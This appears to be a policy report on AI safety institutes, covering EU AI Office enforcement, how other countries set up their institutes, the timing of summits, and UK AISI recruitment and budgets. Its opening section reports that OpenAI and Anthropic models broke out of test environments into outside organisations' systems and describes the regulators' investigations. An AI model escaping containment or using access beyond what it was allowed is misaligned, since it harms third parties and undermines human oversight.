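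In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, Euronext reported, and an official said a more formal follow-up was possible.

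Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests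 for information* that he had found the Office "very cooperative" until then, and that he thought the requests showed it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

Three weeks is quick for a new regulator, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

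*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open them, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

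The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

If a company was already selling a tested model in the EU, its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk probably applied during the tests too. If the model was unreleased, the Commission will find it harder to argue that the Act covered it, even though the tests harmed organisations outside the laboratory.

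## Where other governments placed their institutes, and when they launched them

Governments outside the EU created their AI safety bodies without waiting for a law, and none gave its body power over companies at the outset. Some put the body inside a ministry, agency or university, while others linked existing organisations under a new name. Kenya has no institute but belongs to the institutes' international network.

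| Country | Form | Host | Basis in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Unit in a public agency, steered by many ministries | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | None, though a bill is in preparation |
| Canada | Unit in a ministry, with research partners | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| Australia | Unit in a ministry | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |
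| Singapore | University centre | Nanyang Technological University | None |
| South Korea | Part of a research institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | AI Basic Act, since January 2026 |
| France | Coordinating committee with no legal personality | The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None |
| India | Hub with partner institutions | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | None |
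| China | Association of existing groups | No single host | None |
| Kenya | No institute | None | None |

### Agencies and ministries

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced Japan's institute on 21 December 2023. He said that "international awareness of AI safety has been growing" and that Japan needed a body to research test methods and create standards. According to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, the government was also considering having the institute accredit AI companies.

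The institute opened on 14 February, a few weeks later than planned and without that role. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), from Japan's economy ministry, METI, listed three "provisional" tasks: researching standards for safety evaluations, examining how to carry them out, and working with the British and American institutes. Almost six weeks after the opening, a slide from Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) still marked the institute's scope as provisional. Officials had opened the institute before settling its mandate, even though the nearest summit was more than three months away.

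The secretariat of Japan's institute sits in the IPA, a public agency for information technology. Nine ministries and agencies took part at the launch. AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025) lists twelve, along with five research and technical organisations. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety, and the institute's director chairs a committee that oversees its projects. This arrangement gives every interested ministry a say, but it also makes the institute answer to many bodies.

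Japan may soon write the institute into law. Its AI law of May 2025 lets the government investigate and advise companies but has no penalties. On 18 November 2026, a government working group proposed safety and reporting duties for providers of highly capable AI and a bigger but unspecified role for the institute, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Companies would face penalties only for failing to report or disobeying an order. The duties would also apply to foreign providers with enough users in Japan. A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

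The working group gave two main reasons for the change: growing concern about AI-assisted cyber-attacks and weapons, and some companies' refusal to cooperate with an earlier inquiry. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about the review at an AI security meeting hosted by France, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The meeting did not start the review, as the working group had first met on 28 October, twelve days before she spoke.

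Canada took longer to design its institute. It promised one in April 2024, ahead of its annual budget, and opened it in November. In between, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* set out more ambitious options. It argued that an institute inside a single department would have less authority and reach, and that Canada could consider letting the institute block unsafe releases or compel companies to provide their models. These powers would have required a new law.

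After seven months of preparation, the Canadian government chose the simpler form, a unit in its industry ministry. Britain had chosen much the same legal form in a hurry. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs one part of the research programme, and the National Research Council runs another on the government's own priorities. An AI bill that might have supplied some legal powers died in January 2025, when the Prime Minister ended the parliamentary session.

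Australia joined the international network in 2024 but did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. Ministers placed it in the industry ministry. They wanted technical staff inside government who could test new systems, share information about risks and advise regulators on gaps in existing law. By July 2026 the institute's staff had contributed to the network's guidance on testing, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

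### Universities and research institutes

On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 to work on technologies that make digital systems more trustworthy. Its new mandate covers testing, safer model design and ways to show where AI-generated content came from. The government wanted it to fill gaps in the science and bring the country's researchers together.

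*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the European think tank CFG, compares institutes built from scratch with those that grew out of existing bodies. CFG thought that new institutes could move faster, while older hosts brought expertise but also more bureaucracy. Singapore was an exception, because its centre had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses by 2024. CFG wrote when most institutes were only months old, so it could compare how quickly they started but not how good their work was.

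South Korea placed its institute in ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. President Yoon Suk-yeol committed to it at the Seoul summit, and it opened on 27 November 2024. It evaluates AI risks, studies policy and develops safety techniques. The science ministry said the institute would be a partner for Korean companies rather than a regulator, and would help them deal with risks that might hold them back abroad.

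South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act 29 days after the country's AI safety institute opened, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. As with the Peace Corps, the legislature confirmed a body that the executive had already created. The law allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not require it, so a future minister could shrink the institute, or perhaps stop running it, without asking the Assembly to change the law.

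### Committees, hubs and associations

France announced its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It created no new legal body because the government judged that the expertise already existed but needed coordination. The Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer INESIA jointly. It connects four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and a government unit that studies digital platforms. Its work covers national security risks, support for AI regulation, and tests of how well models perform. Inria and LNE were already working together on an AI evaluation centre, which CFG dates to July 2024.

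India announced its institute one day before France. The electronics and IT ministry coordinates it through the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also funds computing power and Indian models. Universities and other partners do the research. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted tests and tools suited to India's languages and social conditions, which foreign institutes were unlikely to develop.

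China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is even looser. It was launched during the Paris summit in February 2025 and brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. It has no testing mandate comparable to Britain's, and much of its purpose is to represent Chinese experts abroad. An earlier group, the Chinese AI Safety Network, had even weaker ties to the state. Araujo and colleagues found that it had an English website but no Chinese one, and doubted that the network had contributed much to the projects listed there.

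Araujo and colleagues predicted a second wave of institutes that would give innovation and the benefits of AI as much weight as safety, an approach that might appeal more to developing countries. South Korea's emphasis on competitiveness and the word "development" in the Chinese association's name fit this prediction. Australia's institute, the latest on the list, fits it less well because its tasks resemble those of the early British institute.

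Governments also needed representatives to send to international meetings. CFG suggests that the European Commission gave its AI Office the duties of a safety institute when governments announced the network, after the Office's original role had been designed around the AI Act. France, India and China could likewise name a representative quickly by relabelling existing organisations.

### How close the launches were to summits

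If summits set the timing, announcements and openings should cluster around them. The table shows the number of days between each date and the nearest day of an international meeting. The meetings are the four summits held so far and the gathering of institutes in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024.

The announcement date is the day a leader or minister publicly committed the government to creating the body. Opening dates are harder to define. The US opening date is the day the Commerce Secretary named a director, and the EU opening date is the day the Commission's decision took effect.

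| Body | Announced | Days from a meeting | Opened | Days from a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26 October 2023 | 6 | 2 November 2023 | 0 |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | 0 | 7 February 2024 | 97 |
| Japan | 21 December 2023 | 49 | 14 February 2024 | 97 |
| European Union | 24 January 2024 | 83 | 21 February 2024 | 90 |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | 44 | 12 November 2024 | 8 |
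| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 0 | 27 November 2024 | 6 |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | 0 | 22 May 2024 | 0 |
| India | 30 January 2025 | 11 | In stages | – |
| France | 31 January 2025 | 10 | 31 January 2025 | 10 |
| China | 11 February 2025 | 0 | 11 February 2025 | 0 |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | 83 | Planned for early 2026 | – |

Seven of the eleven announcements (64 per cent) came within 14 days of a meeting, as did six of the nine dated openings (67 per cent).

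To see whether that is a lot, one needs the share of all days that lie so close to a meeting. A two-day meeting with 14 days on either side covers 30 days, and the five-day summit in New Delhi covers 33. From 7 June 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced the first summit, to the end of November 2026 there were 1,273 days. The share is therefore

(4 × 30 + 33) ÷ 1,273 = 153 ÷ 1,273 ≈ 12 per cent.

About five times as many announcements fell near meetings as would be expected if governments had picked days at random. If they had also picked independently of each other, the chance of seven or more of the eleven announcements falling near a meeting would be below one in 10,000.

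That figure overstates the evidence, because the governments did not choose independently. The seven announcements came around only three summits: two at Bletchley, two at Seoul and three at Paris. Britain, South Korea and France each hosted the summit nearest their own announcement, and hosts have special reasons to have something to show. Excluding those three countries, four of the remaining eight announcements were close to a summit.

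The ratio also depends on the period chosen, because most of the institutes appeared while meetings were frequent. Between the start of the Bletchley window and the end of the Paris one, 24 per cent of days were within 14 days of a meeting, and seven of the ten announcements in that period fell on such days. This lowers the ratio from about five to about three, but the announcements are still clearly bunched around meetings.

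The count of openings depends more on definitions. If San Francisco is excluded because it was a working meeting rather than a summit, Canada and South Korea drop out, and only four of nine openings fall close to a meeting. Dating the EU's office from 29 May 2024, when it got its leadership, would add one, since that was a week after Seoul. AISI Japan's overview also dates the office to May 2024, so official lists differ on when an institute begins. Among announcements, Australia's would count if the list of meetings included San Diego, where the network met in early December 2025.

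With eleven cases, reclassifying one body changes the result by nine percentage points. The list may also over-represent bodies that governments promoted at summits, because a testing unit that nobody presented abroad is less likely to be called an AI safety institute. The dates are good evidence that governments timed announcements for meetings, but they cannot show that a government would have created no institute without those meetings.

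The gap between announcing and opening an institute is more informative about its design. Singapore, France and China could announce and open on the same day because each relied on organisations that already existed. Canada took 219 days and South Korea 190, and both opened within about a week of the San Francisco meeting. A government that wants a working institute by a summit therefore has a good reason to relabel or coordinate existing organisations.

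Japan and Australia also created their institutes without a new law, although neither announced its institute close to a summit. A deadline therefore does not explain why governments avoided legislation. Ministers seem to prefer institutions they can set up themselves, even when they have time to pass a law.

### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments pledged to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but are not among the ten, and Kenya became a member without having joined the agreement.

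Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the network's members to choose urgent work that suited their skills and that they could do better together. It suggested that members try to agree on some safety practices, especially companies' safety frameworks.

The United States chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in its first year. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the name change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. AISI Japan dates the new name to February 2026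 instead, the month of the New Delhi summit.

The members had different reasons for liking the new focus on measurement. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, stressed public trust, which the government considered vital to adoption. NIST wrote that the emerging consensus reflected many of its own centre's efforts, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Governments can cooperate on measurement without agreeing about how dangerous AI is or whether to regulate it. But a network devoted to measurement may offer little guidance on what a government should do about a worrying result.

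NAAIMES's first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), has the same limit. The members completed it in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, twenty months after the San Francisco meeting. It is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade, often by using another language model.

The guidance takes evaluators through the work in order:

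1. Decide why the test is needed and define the ability to be measured, such as answering graduate-level science questions.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures that ability. It must not be so easy that all the best models score near the top, and models should not have seen its questions in training.
3. Grade every model's answers by the same rules. The prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find the best that each can do.
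4. Try different prompts and settings to bring out abilities that a model does not show by default, and record each change.
5. Run the test, keep logs and look for errors.

The network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards what is easy to score, and advises them to check a sample against human judgement.

This advice is useful to a new testing firm because two laboratories that follow it should get more comparable results. But the members left out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. They also excluded attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model makes a person better at a dangerous task. These are among the hardest parts of testing frontier models and close to what Britain founded its institute to do. The members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice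 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Several members published their own papers on questions the group had left open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start from the decision their results would inform. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute asked evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and use their results, while accepting that they should withhold details that could help an attacker.

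### A scientific report written to summit dates

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, now called the International AI Safety Report. Each main edition has appeared just before a summit. The interim edition came out on 17 May 2024, four days before Seoul. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, twelve days before Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before New Delhi.

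The writers had only a few months before the Seoul summit, the first of these dates, which was too little time to finish the review. They published an interim version and spent another eight months on the full one.

To meet the second date, the writers stopped on 5 December 2024, 67 days before the Paris summit, because dozens of experts had to agree on the text and governments had to comment on it. Later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored far better than earlier models on tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It was too late to rework the chapters, so Bengio added a note at the front saying that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that the main text did not take the results into account.

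In October and November 2025 the team published two short updates between the main editions, because a yearly report could not keep up. The updates only partly solve the problem, because delegates still want a document they can read before they arrive, so the writers have to stop weeks earlier.

The summits probably also helped the report. Without their deadlines, a large group of scientists with other jobs could easily have kept revising, and governments would have had less reason to return their comments on time. The fixed dates gave the report a regular audience of ministers, but they also meant leaving out the latest evidence, which in AI is often the most important.

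### Calls for action in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting and called for closer cooperation on safety, but did not sign either.

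Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a more specific request, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Secretary-General cannot bind governments, so this is a political deadline, like a summit date.

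An earlier deadline gives some reason for doubt. In Seoul, governments promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier models by the Paris summit nine months later. CFG called this a "common deadline" for all the institutes and warned that where to set the thresholds was still an open technical problem. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and Britain and the United States did not sign it.

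Guterres's year runs until November 2027. The Geneva summit in June 2027 is the obvious place to present a draft, and Japan also hopes to host a summit soon. Negotiators can work towards the two dates, but most governments do not belong to the institutes' network, and the United States and China have both stayed out of the less demanding Paris Call.

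## Recruiting specialists and paying for them

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies that build them. A government that wants to hire these specialists has to compete with private salaries while following hiring rules designed for ordinary officials. British records cover both the rush before the Bletchley summit and the three years since, so they can be used to separate the summit's effect on Britain's hiring from that of the job market.

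### From one researcher to more than a hundred

In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one frontier AI researcher. The table shows the team's growth, based on the progress reports that Ian Hogarth wrote as chair. The last row comes from *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute.

| Date | People | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
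|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 |
| September 2023 | Not given | More than 50 |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | 168 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers | Not given |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, about 200 staff in all | Not given |

The Taskforce judged itself by its researchers' combined years of experience, which Hogarth later called its "core KPI" (key performance indicator). This measure has some merit because a headcount doesn't distinguish ten new graduates from ten people who have trained large models, and only the experienced ten could start testing straight away.

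However, the total is a poor measure of what a government can do. It can rise even when nobody joins. If 23 researchers stay in their jobs for three months, they add almost six years, which would be about a third of the 18-year rise that Hogarth reported between November and January. The total also leaves out skills that the institute needed just as badly. A microbiologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen may have no experience of frontier AI. The total also doesn't show how much time people gave to the institute. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger returned to academia after about six months.

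In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce planned to make its team another ten times bigger. By February 2024 its 23 researchers had 168 years' experience between them, or about seven years each. At that average, a total of 500 years would have taken nearly 70 people. UK AISI probably passed 500 years as it grew to 100 technical staff, but it had stopped publishing the total. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), issued in May, gives only a headcount.

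Persuading researchers to join was the hardest part of the job, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report. Industry pay had "ballooned", and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote. The Taskforce could also offer early access to several companies' models and, later, time on a national supercomputer in Bristol. The AI Security Institute still recruits by offering more than pay. Its August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promises "direct lines to No. 10".

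The Taskforce relied on secondments and partner organisations for much of the expertise it could not hire. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment, for example. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023, and UK AISI had more than 20 by the following February. Partners could start work within weeks, but much of the knowledge of how to build a test stayed with them.

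### Hiring without open competition

British law requires the civil service to choose people on merit after a fair and open competition. The principle goes back to Victorian reformers who wanted to stop ministers and officials from giving government jobs to friends and relatives. The requirement also slows hiring. In the AI industry, a candidate can normally start work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

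The Civil Service Commission regulates civil service recruitment and can waive the requirement for competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Its *Exceptions* page lists ten kinds of appointment that can be made this way, including temporary posts, secondments and people with highly specialist skills. Departments can make most temporary appointments themselves, and the Commission audits them.

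The rules are stricter for well-paid posts. The Commission must approve each exception in advance if the post is at or above Pay Band 2, the grade of a civil service director, or has a salary at that level, which starts at around £100,000. Good AI engineers often earn that much, so UK AISI needed the Commission's approval to hire some of its engineers as well as its directors.

In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Commission, and together they tried out "class approvals", which work as follows:

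1. The department makes a case for a type of role. DSIT argued that the institute had to work quickly towards an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.
2. The Commission approves a limited number of appointments before the department has chosen anyone, and sets conditions on the type of role and how the department fills it.
3. The institute puts each candidate through several technical and behavioural interviews.
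4. The department reports every appointment to the Commission at regular intervals, and the Commission publishes most of the names at Pay Band 2 and above every six months.

The Commission started with a few appointments and raised the department's allowance once it was satisfied with the institute's reporting. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* shows how the institute used this freedom in 2025. Fifteen of the 33 appointments went to UK AISI, including the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer, as well as research and software engineers. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments, while the other 18, elsewhere in government, were all secondments. The list leaves out names that the Commission kept confidential and everyone below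 Pay Band 2, so the institute probably hired more people this way.

If the 15 contracts began when DSIT reported them, they end between April and October 2027, some before the Geneva summit and some after it. The Commission must approve any extension at this level. Under a separate exception, departments can make some temporary staff permanent.

The Commission says the pilot succeeded without lowering standards. But it helped design the scheme, so it is not a neutral judge, and its account gives no figures for how much faster the institute could hire. The interviews guard against incompetence but do less to prevent hiring from a narrow circle, because people who never hear of a job can't apply for it, and AI safety is a small field in which many researchers already know each other.

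Appointments by exception also carry a political risk. Several in the civil service attracted public attention in the summer of 2024, and the Commission reviewed those that departments had made on their own authority that July and August. It found fewer than usual for such a period and was largely satisfied with how departments had handled them, but it asked for clearer justifications and better tracking. When it checked again in December 2025, about half of the organisations had fully carried out its recommendations and the rest had partly done so. The review covered the whole civil service and made no specific finding about UK AISI.

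### Pay at the top

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for two equal leaders. The director would run policy, national security work and operations, while the chief research officer would lead the science. The figures below come from the adverts, *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer*.

| | Director | Chief research officer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £100,000–£162,500 | £230,000–£240,000 |
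| Employer's pension contribution at the lowest salary | £28,970 | £66,631 |
| Expected minimum stay | 3 years | 1 year |

At the bottom of each salary range, the scientist earns 2.3 times as much as the director, an equal partner who runs the organisation. The director's range is ordinary for a senior civil servant, so the gap shows how much extra the government thinks it must pay for technical knowledge. With the pension, the research post costs almost £300,000 a year, though a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn far more.

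The government hopes to keep its director for three years but asks the chief research officer to stay for only one. Neither period is binding, but the shorter one suggests that officials did not expect to keep a leading researcher for long.

Both adverts promised a fair and open competition. Shortlisted candidates would face a take-home task, an informal interview, a session with staff and a final panel. By 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell were signing as the institute's directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). So the institute could combine open competition with special pay when it had a few months to recruit, and it did not need an exception for every scarce specialist.

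### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth had agreed to sell his AI investments, and all the Taskforce's recruits came under DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When they leave, they also fall under the business appointment rules, which can make a former official wait before starting a new job or ban them from lobbying the government for up to two years.

Selling shares ends a financial interest but does not change where people have worked or where they may want to work next. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before she joined the Taskforce, and became UK AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and UK AISI has tested models from both companies. The institute hired Leung and Irving for that experience,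 and a rule against hiring former employees would have excluded many of the best candidates.

The short contracts probably make the problem harder. An engineer on a 24-month contract will soon need another job, and the companies that build frontier models are among the employers most interested in someone who tests them. The business appointment rules apply only once a person is leaving, and the temptation to stay on good terms with a future employer begins before then, though it need not influence anyone's findings.

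Governments can also have conflicts of interest. Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but the government will depend on the two companies for donated credits while UK AISI looks for faults in their models.

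### Hiring in Washington and Brussels

American law caps pay at a lower level. NIST has its own system of pay bands, but most of its salaries could not exceed about $195,000 in 2025. Britain's chief research officer would start on about $309,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate. NIST does have ways to hire quickly. After President Biden's executive order, the government's personnel office let agencies appoint AI specialists without ranking candidates in the usual way. A 1970 law also lets NIST borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which can go on paying them.

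Hiring quickly did not help NIST keep people. In January 2025 TIME suggested that the British institute's main attraction might be its stability, given the uncertainty in Washington. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's director, left the next month. The Trump administration then told agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who are mostly in their first year or two and have little legal protection. News reports suggested that NIST could lose almost 500 of them. It dismissed several dozen in March, and other staff took a government-wide offer to resign with several months' pay.

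Such a cut is especially dangerous for a young institute, because almost everyone there is new. Britain's two-year contracts create a similar weakness, because a minister who wanted a smaller institute could let them run out without dismissing anyone.

The European Commission usually fills permanent posts through long competitions, but for the AI Office it advertised for technology specialists as contract agents, a category of temporary staff. Under EU staff rules, the Commission can employ them for at most six years and must normally choose citizens of member states. Six years is long enough to learn the job and see an investigation through, but the nationality rule excludes most American and British researchers, who make up a large part of the field. When Britain advertised for a chief research officer in 2026, it said it would consider people of many nationalities through a special route.

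The Office's powers may help it recruit, since its staff can require a company to answer their questions. But its evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, so legal powers and a known start date had not been enough to build a large team.

### Three kinds of budget figure

Governments describe spending on their institutes in three ways, and journalists often compare figures that don't match.

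A headline sum is the total a government announces, often without saying what period it covers. One example is the £100 million Britain announced for the Taskforce in April 2023.

Ministers set aside £240 million for UK AISI in Britain's Spending Review of June 2025, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT (2025) later gave yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30. This multi-year plan guides officials but does not bind them, because the department kept the right to move money between years and to cut work that did not deliver results.

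An annual appropriation is money that a legislature approves for a single year. Congress approved $10 million for the American institute this way in March 2024, and it has to decide again each year. Britain's Parliament also votes annually, but it approves large totals for a whole department, and ministers then divide them up. DSIT told Parliament in 2026 that its allocations might change during the year. The department closed that year, so the government had to carry out its four-year plan for UK AISI through another ministry.

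### The budgets on one yearly basis

TIME wrote in January 2025 that Britain's institute, with £100 million, had about ten times the budget of the American one. This compared Britain's headline total with a single year's American budget. The ratio is nearly right for 2025/26, but only because Britain had by then committed much more than £100 million in total.

A fair comparison of the institutes requires dividing each sum by the number of years it covers and converting it into one currency. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. The table uses that rate for every British figure, and round rates of C$1.40 and A$1.50 to the US dollar.

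| Institute | Sum and period | Per year | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2025/26 | £66 million for 1 year | £66 million | $89 million |
| United Kingdom, from 2026/27 | £240 million ÷ 4 years | £60 million | $81 million |
| United States | $10 million for 1 year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Canada | C$50 million ÷ 5 years | C$10 million | $7 million |
| Australia | A$29.9 million ÷ 4 years | A$7.5 million | $5 million |

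The Australian row assumes that the government's figure covers four years, the usual period for an Australian budget measure. If it covers fewer years, the yearly amount is higher.

A comparable figure is hard to isolate for Japan, France and India because their institutes rely on organisations that have their own budgets and other duties. The EU's law does not set a funding amount for the AI Office.

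On this basis, the British institute has about eight times the budget of the American one and more than ten times that of the Canadian. The gap between the countries' total spending is smaller, because the US Department of Energy also pays for tests of nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, which Britain assigned to its institute. The British figure also covers research outside government as well as salaries. UK AISI's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world, partly with other funders' money.

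Britain has since promised more. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, half as much again as the four-year settlement. If the institute receives it in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its yearly budget will be

£60 million + (£120 million ÷ 3) = £100 million,

or about $134 million. Over a longer period the yearly increase would be smaller.

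### What the summit explains

The Taskforce's haste is clearest in its first hires. It tripled its researchers' combined experience in the seven weeks before its second report, which was published two days before the Bletchley summit. It relied on secondments, part-time academics and partner organisations because it had few other ways to find people with eight weeks to go. Some of its best-known recruits left or stepped back within months.

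The class approvals are harder to attribute to the Bletchley summit, because the institute requested them in 2024, after the summit. DSIT still argued that the work was urgent, but it also cited a skills shortage unrelated to any summit. In 2025 the institute was still filling senior technical posts by exception. The United States and the EU also use special routes to hire AI specialists, although they have different deadlines and very different legal systems. A shortage of specialists and low public pay are likelier reasons for the exceptions.

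The contracts are short because the institute hired people under an exception for temporary appointments. These appointments normally last no more than two years, whatever the department's reason for making them.

The deadline may have affected recruitment and pay indirectly, through the institute's legal form. Ministers put the Taskforce inside a department, where civil service rules on both applied from the first day. They had an alternative model in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific projects. ARIA is a statutory body whose staff are not civil servants, so it has more freedom over pay and hiring. Matt Clifford chaired it while he was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. But ARIA took almost two years to set up. Ministers announced it in February 2021, Parliament passed the law creating it a year later, and it formally began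 work in January 2023, so a similar body could not have been set up between June and November.

ARIA has also done better in the budget. DSIT planned to raise ARIA's funding from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, while UK AISI's would fall from £66 million to £60 million. Ministers were therefore not simply holding every technical body's budget flat. The comparison can't show that a statute protects an organisation's funding, because it covers only two bodies and ARIA pays for expensive research programmes that were still growing.

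The Labour government kept, in cash terms, the funding promise its Conservative predecessor made around the Bletchley summit. In November 2023, Viscount Camrose gave a figure of about £400 million for the institute. Spread from the institute's launch to March 2030, the end of the decade's last full financial year, that comes to roughly £62 million a year. Labour's later plans of £66 million and then £60 million are very close to that.

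The settlement, which DSIT described as enough to "maintain current operations", did not protect the money against inflation. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than the institute's budget did in 2025/26. A flat budget is a serious constraint because the institute's main cost is staff, and pay in the market it recruits from is rising fast.

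Healey announced the extra £120 million about eight months after the New Delhi summit and eight months before the Geneva one, so it does not fit the summit calendar well. The French government hosted a smaller meeting on AI security shortly after the announcement, but *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the announcement was part of the annual Budget. It also followed the summer's frightening break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The break-ins and the scheduled Budget seem to have increased UK AISI's income more than any summit since Bletchley.

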